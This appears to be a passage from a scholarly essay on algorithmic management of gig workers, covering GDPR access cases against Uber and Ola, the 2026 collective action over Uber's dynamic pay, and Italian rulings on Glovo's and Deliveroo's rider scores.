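One advocate described the data Ola supplied as "horse shit". It took a great deal of analysis to understand, and Ola's rules had changed in the three years between the drivers' requests and the appeal judgment. Dubal quotes Ola's explanation of how it allocates trips, which lists a driver's record of accepting and cancelling bookings, distance from the passenger, home location preference, the car's fuel type, lease and maintenance history, the fraud score and dealings with customer care. The list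 begins with "such as", so there may be other factors. It also gives no weights, so a driver cannot tell from it whether to accept more trips or buy an electric car.

However, the list is weak evidence of what the 2023 judgment obliged Ola to add. Dubal's note dates the document to July 2018, two years before the drivers made their requests, and the document has the same title as the one the District Court accepted in 2021. The list shows what Ola was willing to call an explanation before anyone sued.

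Uber had still not given the drivers adequate information about pay and matching when Dubal published her essay in January 2025, 21 months after the judgment. She adds that Uber paid a high penalty instead of providing it. But the €584,000 penalty that ADCU reported in October 2023 was for failing to explain dismissals, not pay or matching.

Drivers also struggled to tell what was missing. Uber's answers to requests in 2019 included telematics, the safety data that a phone records about how someone drives, but Uber left it out in 2020 and 2021. Drivers could not know whether Uber had stopped collecting the data or had decided not to share it. Still, Dubal cites a 2021 report in which Worker Info Exchange wrote that its requests, though very time-consuming, had got some individual workers their jobs back.

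### Why knowing the rule may not help

Dubal's first explanation for these results is that the law treats workers as if they were consumers. A consumer who dislikes what she learns about a company can take her money elsewhere, but a worker usually needs the wage and has to keep working under the direction of the company she has just questioned. Moore similarly argues in *Workers’ right to the subject* that consumers have some freedom to choose whether to buy, whereas workers must sell their labour to live, and that European data law overlooks this difference.

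Under the GDPR, the worker also has to ask. Asking takes time and some technical knowledge, and she may fear that her employer will punish her for it. Employees in EU countries are generally protected against dismissal without just cause, but Dubal points out that automated systems make it harder to detect when a company has invented the cause.

This argument is stronger against consent than against access. An Article 15 request does not depend on the worker's consent, and the Amsterdam court let the Ola drivers use theirs against the company. The Austrian phone customer could try another operator, but also needed one court to recognise the right and another to enforce it. Some of what Dubal attributes to the subordination of workers is the ordinary difficulty of suing a company that does not want to answer.

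Dubal's second argument is that when a system is based on machine learning, the rules an explanation would reveal often depend on how workers compare with one another and keep changing as new data arrive. Under the scientific management of the early twentieth century, by contrast, employers studied a task, set a standard and told workers what it was, and a worker who met it could expect to keep her job. Leaked documents from Amazon, for example, showed that the company dismissed warehouse workers when its system placed their productivity in the bottom 25%. Under such a rule, someone can work as fast as she did last month and still lose her job because her colleagues sped up.

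In a hypothetical warehouse, eight packers pack 70, 74, 78, 80, 84, 88, 92 and 96 parcels an hour, and the employer dismisses the slowest quarter, two people, at the end of the month. If none of them knows the rule, the packers on 70 and 74 lose their jobs. If only the packer on 74 finds out in time and she speeds up to 79, the packer on 78 is dismissed instead of her. If all eight find out and each packs ten more parcels an hour, the packers who started on 70 and 74 are still the slowest two and still lose their jobs. The employer gets 80 more parcels an hour, and the packers are more tired.

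If the employer instead dismissed everyone who scored below 76, the same two people would lose their jobs if they didn't know the threshold. If they did know it, both could keep their jobs without anyone else losing theirs. The kind of explanation the CJEU suggests would be accurate under either rule. The employer could truthfully tell the packer who scored 74 that she would have kept her job with 79. Under the relative rule, that is true only if the other seven workers' scores stay the same, so it is poor advice for next month if they have heard the same thing.

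Only one driver can have each trip, so a driver's chance of getting one depends on what other drivers do. A driver who learns that the software favours whoever is closest to the passenger can gain by waiting outside the station, but if forty drivers learn it and wait there too, most of them gain nothing.

Knowing the standard gives workers little more control if the employer keeps changing it. Packers who learn in March that they need 76 parcels an hour may find in April that they need 82, or that the software now counts errors as well. James Farrar, the former Uber driver who founded Worker Info Exchange, told Dubal, "We understand the logic and then the rule changes."

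A foreman can rank his crew and dismiss the slowest quarter without machine learning, but software makes it easy to rank thousands of people every day and to change the formula without telling them. The argument also does not apply to every decision in the Amsterdam cases. When Uber accuses a driver of sharing his account, his innocence does not depend on how he compares with other drivers. If Uber tells him what made it suspicious, he can answer, and his answer is just as useful if every other driver can do the same.

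A Californian law requires warehouse employers to give workers a written description of their quotas when they are hired and to tell them of changes within 30 days. The state's labour commissioner fined Amazon $5.9 million under the law. According to Dubal, Amazon maintains that its system sets no quotas and that it evaluates workers in relation to how the whole site is performing. If that defence succeeds, an employer could avoid disclosing its standard by making it depend on how other workers perform.

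Disclosure helps the fastest packer even under the relative rule. If the employer has published the rule and a court will enforce it, the employer cannot dismiss the packer on 96 and blame her speed. As with a published rating threshold, this makes the employer's power less arbitrary on Lovett's definition but not on Pettit's, because the packers still have no control over the rule. The GDPR entitles a worker to learn how the employer made a decision but gives her no say in whether the employer should dismiss a quarter of its staff.

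### What drivers can do with an explanation

Farrar first wanted his data for a different lawsuit. In 2016 he and a fellow driver, Yaseen Aslam, sued Uber for treating them as self-employed. Uber argued that it let him run his work like a small business, and showed that in one week he had worked 91 hours and refused 60% of the trips it sent him. Farrar remembered working hard. He found the document Uber had given him when he joined, in which Uber expected a productive driver to complete 1.4 to 1.5 trips an hour, and he had completed more than that. He told Dubal he learned from this that he needed control of his own data to prove that he was an employee.

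Dubal grants that the Amsterdam cases matter because evidence that software scores drivers, assigns their trips and dismisses them helps to show that a company controls their work, which may lead a court to decide that they have employment rights. The evidence is useful even if the rules have since changed, because the drivers need to show that the company made the rules, whatever those rules were. Access to records can also reveal ordinary breaches of the law. If a driver's records show that she earned less than the minimum wage, she can claim the difference without understanding the pricing software.

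Knowledge can also help workers who act together. The eight packers could agree not to speed up, which would spare them the extra effort but not the two dismissals, and each would be tempted to break the agreement to save her own job. They would do better to demand that the employer abandon the rule, which they can do only if they know it exists. Acting together was part of the drivers' plan. ADCU's *Gig economy workers score historic digital rights victory* says that the District Court confirmed the right of unions and other organisations to set up a trust in which drivers pool their data. A pool could show whether Uber pays two drivers differently for similar trips, which neither could see from her own records. Farrar calls data rights part of building a movement. But according to Dubal, about 77% of workers in the EU do not belong to a union, and for them this use of an explanation is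 mostly theoretical.

The remaining defence of transparency is that nobody can contest a decision without some idea of its grounds. Many scholars argue that the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions implies a right to an explanation. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, says that understanding how a system works is arguably the first step towards holding organisations accountable. The driver who lost £30 could not dispute the loss until he knew why Ola had rejected his trips. Dubal could accept this and still object that an explanation is of little use to someone who cannot then challenge the decision. In all these cases drivers also need someone who can act on what they have learned, such as a judge, a union or a manager with the authority to reverse the decision.

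### Weak enforcement

The experiment mostly tested whether a court order could make a company explain itself. It does not show that transparency fails, because Uber's drivers had not received proper explanations and Ola's answers were poor. The Ola drivers made their first requests in June 2020 and waited almost three years for the appeal judgment. A penalty of €4,000 a day, the rate the court set for Uber in the dismissal case, comes to about €1.5 million a year, or roughly one thirty-thousandth of Uber's turnover in 2025. If the pay and matching systems are as valuable as Uber says, a company could rationally pay that much to keep them secret.

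The regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2023), fined Uber €10 million, partly because its privacy statement did not explicitly mention the right to data portability, which is the right to receive one's data in a form that a computer can read and another company can use. Drivers had already gone to court over that right. The fine punished Uber for an incomplete notice but did not give any driver an explanation of how Uber set her pay. Dubal's essay appeared a month before the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, so the drivers in her study had litigated without the judgment's clearer standard.

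Dubal's proposals fit this reading in part. She wants companies to disclose information in machine-readable form without waiting for a request, with outside audits and a right for workers to sue. These improvements to transparency would be pointless if transparency could not work. But she also wants to forbid software from setting wages, writing dismissal rules or dismissing workers. Her argument for these bans does not depend on how Uber and Ola behaved, because two packers would lose their jobs under the relative cutoff even if the employer explained it perfectly.

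The cases are therefore better evidence of weak enforcement than of a failure of transparency, though better enforcement would help with some decisions much more than others. A prompt and specific explanation would have given drivers accused of fraud most of what they needed to defend themselves, provided that someone had to consider their defence. The same explanation of matching or pay would inform a driver but would not help her change the terms, unless she could use it in a lawsuit or in bargaining alongside other drivers. MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026) reports that WIE International's collective action alleges that the way Uber's algorithm sets pay and allocates work is itself unlawful. Uber rejects the allegations.

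## Pay set by algorithm: the 2026 action against Uber

WIE International, a Dutch foundation linked to Worker Info Exchange, filed a collective action against Uber at the Amsterdam District Court on 2 September 2026. It asks the court to forbid the way Uber sets drivers' pay and allocates trips, and to award the drivers compensation. In earlier cases, drivers sought to reverse a dismissal or to make a company explain itself. WIE International's published extract of the summons, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*, defines the group as everyone who has driven at least one trip through the app since 1 December 2020 in the Netherlands, Belgium, Germany, France, Poland, Romania or the United Kingdom. The Irish Examiner's *Uber drivers launch European class action over ‘soulless’ and ‘scary’ AI algorithm* gives the group's size as about 241,000.

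### From a tariff to an offer

When Uber came to Britain, a driver could work out her pay from the miles and minutes of a trip. Uber kept a fixed share of the fare, at first 20% and later 25%. *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, Worker Info Exchange International's campaign page for the lawsuit, dates the end of that system to 2020, when Uber began to fix the price of each trip in advance. Uber later made its own share variable too. *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025), an Oxford study of drivers' pay, dates that change in London to early 2023.

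The passenger's fare and the driver's pay now vary independently. Uber calculates both from the place, the time, the chance that either side will cancel, and other factors it does not disclose. The driver sees the destination and the pay offered, and accepts or declines. She does not see what the passenger is paying, and Uber forbids her to ask.

Many drivers suspect that the amount also depends on the driver. They told reporters that Uber had offered the same job to different people at different rates, and that it pays less for the return leg of a long trip because nobody wants to drive home empty. Mohammed Shirwa, who drives in Rotterdam, said, "It knows you need the job." Dubal calls the practice they describe algorithmic wage discrimination, meaning that people are paid different hourly rates for much the same work, using a changing formula that draws on data about each of them. An employer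 who knew the least that each worker would accept could pay exactly that. The TUC, the federation of British trade unions, describes dynamic pay as "continually probing what rates workers will accept".

Uber denies this. It told the Irish Examiner that it does not adjust the price of a trip to an individual driver's behaviour or use a driver's record of accepting and refusing trips to personalise pay. It says dynamic pricing raises pay for unattractive trips. Yet its chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, told investors that the aim was "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". Both statements could be true. A company can set one price for each trip and still pay some drivers less by showing them worse trips, and the lawsuit challenges how Uber allocates trips as well as how it sets pay.

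### What the foundation claims

WIE International argues that Uber breaches Article 22 of the GDPR because software alone decides which driver gets each trip and sets the pay for it. The foundation also alleges that Uber trained its software on drivers' records without a legal basis and without adequately informing the drivers. Finally, it alleges that Uber sent the records to the United States for over two years without proper safeguards, for which the Dutch regulator had already fined the company.

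The complaint under Article 22 starts from a strong position, because the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held in 2023 that the article covers Uber's matching and pricing. Uber may still invoke the exception for decisions necessary for a contract, since no employee could price a trip in the seconds before a driver has to answer. The drivers can reply that Uber operated for years with published rates per mile and minute. Software calculated those fares too, but from rates the driver already knew.

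The foundation wants Uber to stop, destroy the personal data behind its pricing models, hand over profits it made from the data, and compensate drivers for lost pay, surveillance and uncertainty. Oxera, an economics consultancy that the foundation hired, estimated the lost pay from records of actual trips. In the British data, 66.7% of drivers lost income, on average £5,337 a year. In the Dutch data, 48% did, on average €7,508. TaxiPoint's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* gives the hourly losses of the affected drivers as £3.44 and €7.15.

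Those averages exclude the more than half of Dutch drivers who lost nothing, so multiplying them by 241,000 would not give the size of the claim. Oxera also worked for one side, and Uber had not responded to its figures when the case began.

WIE International must first show that it is entitled to speak for the drivers. Houthoff's *Supreme Court rules on jurisdiction, representativeness and similarity* (2026) reports that, a month before WIE International filed, the Dutch Supreme Court found that the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had set too low a threshold for this in a privacy action against Oracle and Salesforce. Under WIE International's *Participation Agreement*, a litigation funder, Innsworth Capital, pays the costs of the case and may take up to 25% of a driver's compensation if Uber does not cover the funder's fee. A driver who recovered €7,508 could then lose up to €1,877.

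### The Oxford study

The most detailed public evidence comes from drivers' access requests. For two years Binns and colleagues worked with Worker Info Exchange, which 258 British drivers had authorised to request their data from Uber. A typical reply contained 40 to 45 files. The researchers removed names and combined the files into records of more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024. Fifteen drivers helped them choose what to measure. The drivers who went to court in Amsterdam had hoped to pool their data in this way. The result is a success for the right of access, because no single file could have shown how pay had changed across a workforce.

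A driver's hourly pay depends on which hours count. Uber counts the time she spends driving to a passenger and carrying one. A British employment tribunal also counted the time she spends logged in and waiting, and the UK Supreme Court upheld that view in 2021. On the tribunal's definition, average hourly pay fell from £22.20 in the year before dynamic pricing to £19.06 in the year after, adjusted for inflation but before deducting the cost of fuel, insurance and the car. On Uber's definition, it fell from £37.01 to £35.91.

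The drop in pay is 14% when waiting time is counted and 3% when it is not, so most of the loss came from longer waits between trips rather than lower pay for driving. This matters for the lawsuit because waits also grow when more drivers join, and participants in the study's workshop spoke of 10,000 new drivers on the road. Recruiting them costs Uber very little because it does not pay drivers to wait, and it needs no data about existing drivers to reduce their income this way.

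Of the 114 drivers whose records covered both years, 93 earned less per hour after the change and 21 earned more, and their average hourly pay fell from £18.52 to £17.07. Binns and colleagues call this a larger drop than in the whole sample, although their figures show a smaller one. They mention inflation only for the whole sample, which may explain the mismatch. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) states in its *Invitation* (2025), a notice to its members about the planned case, that 82% of longer-serving UK drivers earn less, which matches the 93 out of 114 volunteers.

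Uber says that the percentage it keeps has stayed roughly flat, and the study partly supports this. Uber's mean share of the fare was still 25%, but the median rose to 29%, and on some trips Uber took more than half. On others it paid the driver more than the passenger had paid. Uber tended to take its largest shares from the most expensive trips, so the mean percentage understates its share of total fares. If Uber takes nothing from a £10 fare and half of a £50 fare, its mean share is 25%, but it has kept £25 out of £60, or 42%. What Uber kept for each hour of driving, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in the period up to February 2022 to £11.70 after the change.

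Binns and colleagues also tested whether experience still helps a driver guess what a trip will pay. They trained a statistical model on one year's trips, using more than 60 facts about each, such as distance and time of day, and used it to predict pay in another year. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and a score below 0 is worse than always guessing the average. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 scored −54 on 2023, the year of the change. However, a model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, so part of the collapse may come from oddities in the data for particular years.

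A model trained on 2023 data to predict pay from facts about the trip scored 0.89 on 2024 data. The researchers acknowledge that drivers may therefore be able to learn the new pattern in time. If facts about the trip predict pay this well, personal pricing probably does not change it by much. However, a 50p cut for a particular driver would barely affect the score, because pay differs far more between a two-mile ride and an airport run. The study did not test for personal pricing directly by comparing what two drivers were offered for the same trip.

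The sample is 258 volunteers out of about 100,000 Uber drivers in Britain, and people who sign up with a campaigning organisation may be unhappier than most. The researchers say they cannot separate the effect of dynamic pricing from changes in demand, traffic and the number of drivers. Uber rejected the study, according to TaxiPoint's headline, *Uber rejects University of Oxford study* (2025). The study provides good evidence that pay fell for most of these drivers and that Uber's share became uneven, weaker evidence that the algorithm caused the fall, and still weaker evidence that Uber sets pay individually for each driver.

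### Algorithmic domination

Muldoon and Raekstad treat dynamic pay as a leading example of algorithmic domination, in which an algorithm directly determines, at least in part, how a dominating power operates. "Directly" means that instructions reach the worker without a person interpreting them or deciding anything in between. The definition covers a program that sends a worker a lower pay offer, but not a supervisor who reads a report and then cuts her pay, though he may dominate her in the older way.

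Control over information is one of the managerial powers that Muldoon and Raekstad list. Software increases it because gig companies record every part of the job, while workers have few ways to talk back and often cannot tell whether a person or a program made a decision. A company can use analysts and computers to study the records, while its drivers rely on WhatsApp groups. This control can also shrink, as it did at Uber, which hid the passenger's destination in the 2016 research they cite but now shows it before the driver accepts.

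Dynamic pay adds to a company's power to assign work. By changing pay from minute to minute, a company can bring drivers out at busy times and discourage them from logging off. Brahim Ben Ali, who drove for Uber near Lille until 2019, told Swissinfo, in *‘I’ll be AI’s worst nightmare’*, that high prices drew drivers to areas but were gone by the time they arrived. He also claims that drivers who refused too many trips got fewer offers.

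Ratings extend the power to assess, reward and punish, because they make drivers dependent on passengers' judgments, which drivers can hardly contest. In the apps that Muldoon and Raekstad discuss, a driver may earn guaranteed hourly pay for a high acceptance rate and lose her account for a low one.

Shirwa told reporters that "the boss is the algorithm". Muldoon and Raekstad would disagree, because they place the power with the owners and managers as a group. They deliberately avoid writing that software makes decisions, since that would suggest it is an agent. Even if a system ran with no human intervention, they would trace the domination to the bosses who chose to install it and keep it running. They leave open whether a system could dominate people after everyone behind it had gone.

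### The trip home

Suppose a driver at the end of her shift can choose between a trip to the airport for £10, a trip to the stadium for £9 and a trip to her own suburb for £8. Each takes half an hour. After the airport or the stadium she would have to drive home empty, which costs her £5 in fuel and time. That leaves her £5 from the airport trip, £4 from the stadium trip and £8 from the trip home, so she takes the trip home. She would still take it if it paid any amount above £5.

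The platform's records show that she takes this trip nearly every evening, even when it pays a little less. Its software lowers the offer from £8 to £6, and she accepts. If the passenger pays £11 throughout, the platform's share rises from £3 to £5. Over 230 working days she loses £460.

On the data-protection account, the wrong is how the platform arrived at £6. It recorded her answers to run its dispatch system, then reused them to find out how little she would accept. She can object that this purpose was incompatible with the original one, that the platform had no legal basis for it, and that nobody told her. If she had known, she might have refused the trip home for a week to change the record. She can also invoke Article 22, because software lowered the offer with no human involved. A court might not consider £2 on one evening significant, but it is more likely to consider £460 a year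 significant.

On the power-based account, the platform has turned the trip home into what Pettit calls "Z-minus", a worse version of the same option. The platform dominates her, even though she still takes the trip, because she has no control over the change. It was free to cut the offer to just over £5 or leave it at £8, and it had the same power over her on the evenings when it paid her £8.

Now suppose the platform deletes every individual history and sets fares only from anonymous counts of cars and passengers in each district. The counts show that at six in the evening enough drivers near the stadium will go to her suburb for £6, so the platform offers them all £6. She loses the same £460.

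Little remains of the data-protection complaint. The platform has not profiled her, studied her habits or reused her answers, and the GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data. The platform still needs her location to send her the offer, and a lawyer could argue that Article 22 covers an automated decision that reduces her income. But if she contested the decision, she would have no inaccurate record to correct and no misuse of her history to cite. This variant is also close to Uber's description of its system, which it says calculates fares from real-time information about the trip. If that description is accurate, the drivers' case will depend heavily on the scope of Article 22.

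Most of the power-based complaint still applies, because the platform sets the price alone and can change it tomorrow. The complaint is weaker in part, because the platform can no longer look for her personal limit. Every driver near the stadium also gets the same £6, so they can compare notes and refuse together. Uber's old tariff is a real case of power without personal data. When Uber raised its commission from 20% to 25%, the driver's share of a £20 fare fell from £16 to £15. Everyone could see the new rate, and it applied to all drivers equally, but they could not stop it.

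### Whether this is only a market

Market prices change all the time without anyone's consent. A wheat farmer's crop may lose value overnight, and nobody concludes that the buyers dominate him. AFP, the French news agency, likewise describes dynamic pay in La Nación's *Conductores de Uber de Europa llevan ante la justicia* as a mechanism that adjusts fares and pay to supply and demand. Muldoon and Raekstad concede that republicans disagree about this. Pettit and the political theorist Robert Taylor hold that workers can have considerable control over their work under conditions such as open and competitive markets or a basic income. If those conditions hold for drivers, Uber does not dominate a worker who can leave for another app.

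The comparison with wheat fails in one respect, because no single buyer sets the price of wheat. Uber writes the formula for both the fare and the pay, and keeps the difference. If pay fell only because demand had fallen, passengers would pay less too, but the Oxford study found that passengers paid more while most drivers earned less per hour. A large supply of drivers could still explain part of that, and competition from other apps limits the fares and pay Uber can set.

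Competition protects a driver less when it is harder for her to switch apps. Suppose Uber offers her £6 for a trip home, and a rival app would pay £8 for the same trip, but only after a wait. If she would give up £1 to avoid the wait, the rival's trip is worth £7 to her and she will switch. If she would give up £3, it is worth only £5 and she will accept Uber's £6. Uber loses her if it pays less than £8 minus the amount she would give up, so a driver with quick alternatives is fairly safe and a driver without them is not. Many drivers use several apps. According to Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri (2026), in *The EU Platform Work Directive*, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal gave weight to that freedom in January 2026 when it held that Uber drivers were independent contractors.

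Leaving the trade altogether is harder. A driver has already paid for a car and a licence, and in some periods Ben Ali drove 60 to 70 hours a week for less than €6 an hour. One driver in the Oxford workshop said that they had all agreed to dynamic pricing "because we do not have any other option". Someone who drives on Saturdays to top up a salary can ignore a bad offer. On Lovett's definition, domination is worse the harder it is to leave, so a full-time driver and a Saturday driver are in very different positions, although both belong to the 241,000 and have the same complaints about data.

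Personal pricing, if it occurs, removes a protection that drivers have even in a poor market. Suppose a platform needs three drivers for three identical trips, and the least they will accept is £5, £7 and £8. If it must offer a single price, it has to pay all three £8, or £24 in total. If it knows each driver's limit, it can pay £5, £7 and £8, or £20. Of the £4 it saves, £3 comes from the driver with the fewest alternatives. Under a single price, she earns more because the others will not accept as little as she would, and she does not have to bargain or even know them.

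Uber's way of setting pay differs from both individual salary negotiation and airline pricing. Employers have always bargained with people individually, but a job applicant can name a figure and ask colleagues what they earn. An Uber driver can only accept or decline an offer, and Uber records each answer without showing her how it calculated the offer. Airlines charge passengers different fares for the same flight, but a passenger seldom depends on one airline for a living.

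The market objection therefore succeeds for drivers who can easily leave and who get the same price as everyone else, but not for a driver who depends on one app that sets her pay individually. Whether Uber has drivers in that position is partly a question of fact, which the Amsterdam court may have to examine. The court can decide the claim under Article 22 without asking how dependent anyone is. That makes the claim simpler to bring for a very large group, but the court then need not distinguish a driver with no alternatives from one who drives only on Saturdays.

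CoopCycle, a European federation of delivery co-operatives, is one of the worker-owned platforms that Muldoon and Raekstad propose as an alternative. Its software matches orders with couriers by location and estimates routes and times. Members can decide together what the software should aim for and how long a delivery may take, and they share the profits. Muldoon and Raekstad think such a business would not need dynamic pricing to discipline anyone. It might still need dynamic pricing to get cars to a stadium after a match, but the drivers would have set the rule and could change it.

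A co-operative would still have to compete in the market. If Uber kept passenger fares low, the members might have to vote to pay themselves £6 for the trip home, and the driver would lose the same £460. Muldoon and Raekstad cite the Marxist Rosa Luxemburg, who argued that co-operatives facing competition either turn into ordinary capitalist firms or dissolve. They also cite research on Mondragon, the large group of co-operatives in the Basque Country, and warn that managers can come to dominate members who do not use their votes.

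## Hidden scores at Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy

Food couriers for Deliveroo and Glovo in Italy could book shifts in advance through an app. Both companies used software that scored each courier and let those with the best scores book first. Between 2021 and 2024, the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, fined the two companies a total of €10.1 million. A court in Bologna dealt with Deliveroo's scores under anti-discrimination law instead. That law concerns whether a rule puts one group at a disadvantage, regardless of how the company handles data or how much power it has.

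### Three fines

The Garante first fined Foodinho, Glovo's Italian company, €2.6 million in June 2021. Inside Privacy's *Italian Supervisory Authority Fines Foodinho Over Its Use of Performance Management Algorithms* reports that Foodinho had failed to protect riders against discriminatory automated decisions. *Algorithms and Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary by the law firm Portolano Cavallo, adds that the Garante ordered the company to check that its software for booking shifts and assigning orders did not discriminate. A Milan court annulled the decision in April 2022, and the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest civil court, overturned that judgment in September 2023. Foodinho did not pursue the case further, so the decision is now final, but the order to check for discrimination had no force during the 17 months between the two judgments.

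The Garante fined Deliveroo €2.5 million in July 2021. According to Hunton's *Italian Garante Fines Deliveroo 2.5M Euros for Unlawful Processing of Personal Data*, the company had not properly told about 8,000 riders how its algorithm managed their shifts. Another law firm, Willkie (2021), reports that Deliveroo also recorded each rider's position every 12 seconds and kept the records for six months. The Garante ordered Deliveroo to explain its systems and to check periodically that their results were correct.

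The third investigation began after Sebastian Galassi was killed in a road accident in Florence on 1 October 2022 while delivering for Glovo. Two days later his account received a message that Glovo had deactivated it because he had broken its terms and conditions. The resulting decision, Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), explains that an employee had disabled the account so that nobody else could use it, and that the system sent the same standard message whenever an account changed status. Foodinho called this human error and argued that the GDPR does not protect the dead. The Garante replied that the error lay in how the company had set up its system, and that living riders received the message too.

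The message misled the living riders in a different way, because it read as final. In fact, a rider accused of fraud had six days to reply, and one whose documents had expired could send new ones and start work again. In 2022 Foodinho deactivated 6,369 accounts in Italy and blocked accounts 53,861 times. The false sentence in the automatic email broke the data protection rules on accuracy and fairness, but it would not obviously have broken any law on the power to dismiss. It also mattered for the riders' power to resist, since people rarely contest a decision they think is final.

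Foodinho's terms allowed Glovo to disable any account "for any reason or no reason". The Garante objected that this was untrue, since the company had told inspectors that it disabled accounts only in specified cases. A republican like Pettit would object to the clause even if it were true, because it describes almost exactly what he means by a master. Foodinho could have satisfied the transparency rules by describing its actual procedure while keeping the right to change it.

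### The scores

Glovo riders knew they had an "excellence score", which decided who could book first when new shifts opened on Mondays and Thursdays at 4 p.m. The score covered their last 28 days on the platform. In Florence, 45% of it depended on the number of orders delivered, 33% on customers' ratings, 17% on working at busy times, mainly Saturday and Sunday evenings, and 5% on turning up for booked shifts. Foodinho told the Garante that riders were free to choose their shifts, but its records showed that some shifts in Rome and Milan filled up every day.

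The system also stretched the scores in each city to fill a scale from 0 to 5. In the company's example, if the lowest rider had 4 and the highest 5, the lowest became 0 and the highest stayed at 5. If the scale stretched evenly, a rider on 4.2 would get 1.0. If the lowest rider then improved to 4.1, the score of the rider on 4.2 would fall to about 0.6, although her own work had not changed. As with the relative productivity targets in warehouses, an accurate explanation would not help her much. Foodinho later told the Garante that it intended to remove this step.

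Inspectors found a second score, called "rating", that the company could not explain at first. Glovo's software still calculated it from customers' feedback, although Glovo used it only in countries where it had a different business model. Since 2021 the app had given every Italian rider a fixed value of 4.5. The Garante found this unlawful because the figure was inaccurate and served no purpose. It is hard to see how giving every rider the same unused score wronged any particular rider. The better reason for prohibiting such scores is that a company that doesn't know which scores it keeps cannot reliably tell riders how it uses them.

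Foodinho denied making solely automated decisions, and submitted an expert report to show that people carried out the deactivations. The expert had searched the database only for records with an operator's email address, so the search could not have found any deactivation the software made alone. The Garante was not persuaded by the denial. It accepted that Foodinho could rely on the GDPR's exception for decisions necessary for a contract, but found that the company had not provided the safeguards that the exception requires. For instance, riders could complain about customers' ratings but could not see which order a bad rating came from.

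### Tracking without a decision

Until 22 August 2023 the Glovo app could send a rider's position even when she had not opened it, and it also did so while running in the background outside her shifts. Foodinho stated in its privacy notices that it located riders only while they were making deliveries. It gave 65 of its own employees and more than 230 call-centre staff permission to view the live map of riders, and it planned to keep location data for up to ten years. Foodinho said that Google Maps, which was built into the app, collected the off-shift positions on its own schedule, that a bug in 2021 might have caused continuous tracking, and that the company never used the positions it received.

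Suppose a rider's phone reported where she spent her Sunday, but nobody looked at the data or used it to make a decision about her. On the data-protection account, the company has still wronged her, because it took information about her private life that it had no reason to have and told her it was not collecting it. The Garante did not need to show that any rider had lost a shift.

Republican theorists have a good reply, because holding riders' location data gives a company power over them even if it never uses the data. Foodinho could have looked up who had been to a union meeting or worked for a rival app, and the riders could not have stopped it. Under a theory that counts only actual losses, nothing would be wrong here, so the data protection and domination accounts are closer to each other than either is to that theory.

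But the republican reply depends on the company having power over the rider. If a rider quits but the app on her phone still reports where she sleeps, she has much the same complaint as before. Yet Glovo can no longer withhold shifts from her, so it has lost most of the power that was supposed to explain the complaint. Republicans could answer that anyone who knows enough about her could threaten or embarrass her, but the company would then dominate her because of the data it holds, and data protection describes that more directly.

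Data sharing raises the same difficulty. Foodinho sent riders' email addresses, phone numbers and identification numbers to Braze, which sends messages to riders on its behalf, and identification numbers to mParticle, which combines customer data. Foodinho said both firms were contractors working under its instructions. Neither firm could dismiss a rider, so an account of harm based on domination by a boss does little to explain how sharing data with them could harm riders.

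Italian law also has a surveillance rule that is much closer to the republican idea of control. Article 4 of the Workers' Statute of 1970 requires employers to get an agreement with workers' union representatives or permission from the labour inspectorate before using equipment that can monitor workers remotely. According to Eurofound's *Italy privacy authority fines Foodinho 5 million euro for rider data breaches*, Foodinho never began that process. The company argued that the article did not apply because its riders were self-employed. The rule would let riders' representatives bargain over tracking before it starts, whereas a privacy notice only tells riders about it.

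For all these breaches the Garante fined Foodinho €5 million in November 2024, the fourth-largest of 213 employment fines listed in GDPR Enforcement Tracker's *Foodinho Srl*. Foodinho had to rewrite its messages and have trained staff check its algorithms' decisions. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Data Protection Authority ruling in investigation into Foodinho for privacy violations*, the Garante also ordered it to stop sharing riders' locations and using facial recognition. The company had required riders to take selfies to prove that they had not rented out their accounts, a practice linked to labour exploitation. The Garante found no law that allowed the selfie checks, and noted that a rider could pass one and then hand over the phone. According to the University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *The Privacy Supervisor sanctions Foodinho for personal data breaches*, the company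 had unlawfully processed the data of over 35,000 riders.

These orders have practical effects for riders, since a ban on facial recognition removes one way of locking them out of work. The EU's Platform Work Directive now also bans some kinds of data collection outright, including collection outside working time. But the Garante's decision left Foodinho free to rank its riders.

### The strike in Bologna

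On 16 December 2019 three local unions of the CGIL, Italy's largest union federation, sued Deliveroo over its ranking of riders. Every Monday Deliveroo let riders book shifts for the following week in three stages. The 15% with the best statistics chose from 11 a.m., the next 25% from 3 p.m., and everyone else from 5 p.m. A rider who testified for the unions said he could book up to 40 hours in the first group, 13 to 17 in the second, and one or two in the third. Riders could also log in without a booking if a zone had a free place, but the witness said he had never found one.

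Tribunale di Bologna's *Ordinanza* (2021), the court's order of 31 December 2020, describes the two measures behind the ranking. "Reliability" fell when a rider missed a booked shift, and "participation" rose when he made himself available between 8 and 10 p.m. from Friday to Sunday. Riders could log in only from inside the delivery zone, and the software counted a shift as missed if they had not logged in within 15 minutes of its start.

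A rider who joined a strike and stayed at home therefore lowered his reliability score, and if the strike fell on a weekend evening, his participation score could fall too. Deliveroo replied that he could log in and refuse every order. The judge, Chiara Zompì, answered that he would then have to go to his workplace to strike. He could also have cancelled his shift in advance, but Deliveroo would have replaced him and the strike would have had no effect.

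Deliveroo said that its software had no information about why riders missed shifts and was not meant to have any. The judge found that ignoring the reasons was what made the system discriminatory. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral rule puts people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, whether or not the employer intends it. The Court of Cassation had held earlier in 2020 that the "personal beliefs" protected by Italian equality law include union activity. Deliveroo put strikers at a disadvantage by treating them like riders who missed shifts for no good reason. The same reasoning covered riders who were ill, had a disability or were looking after a sick child.

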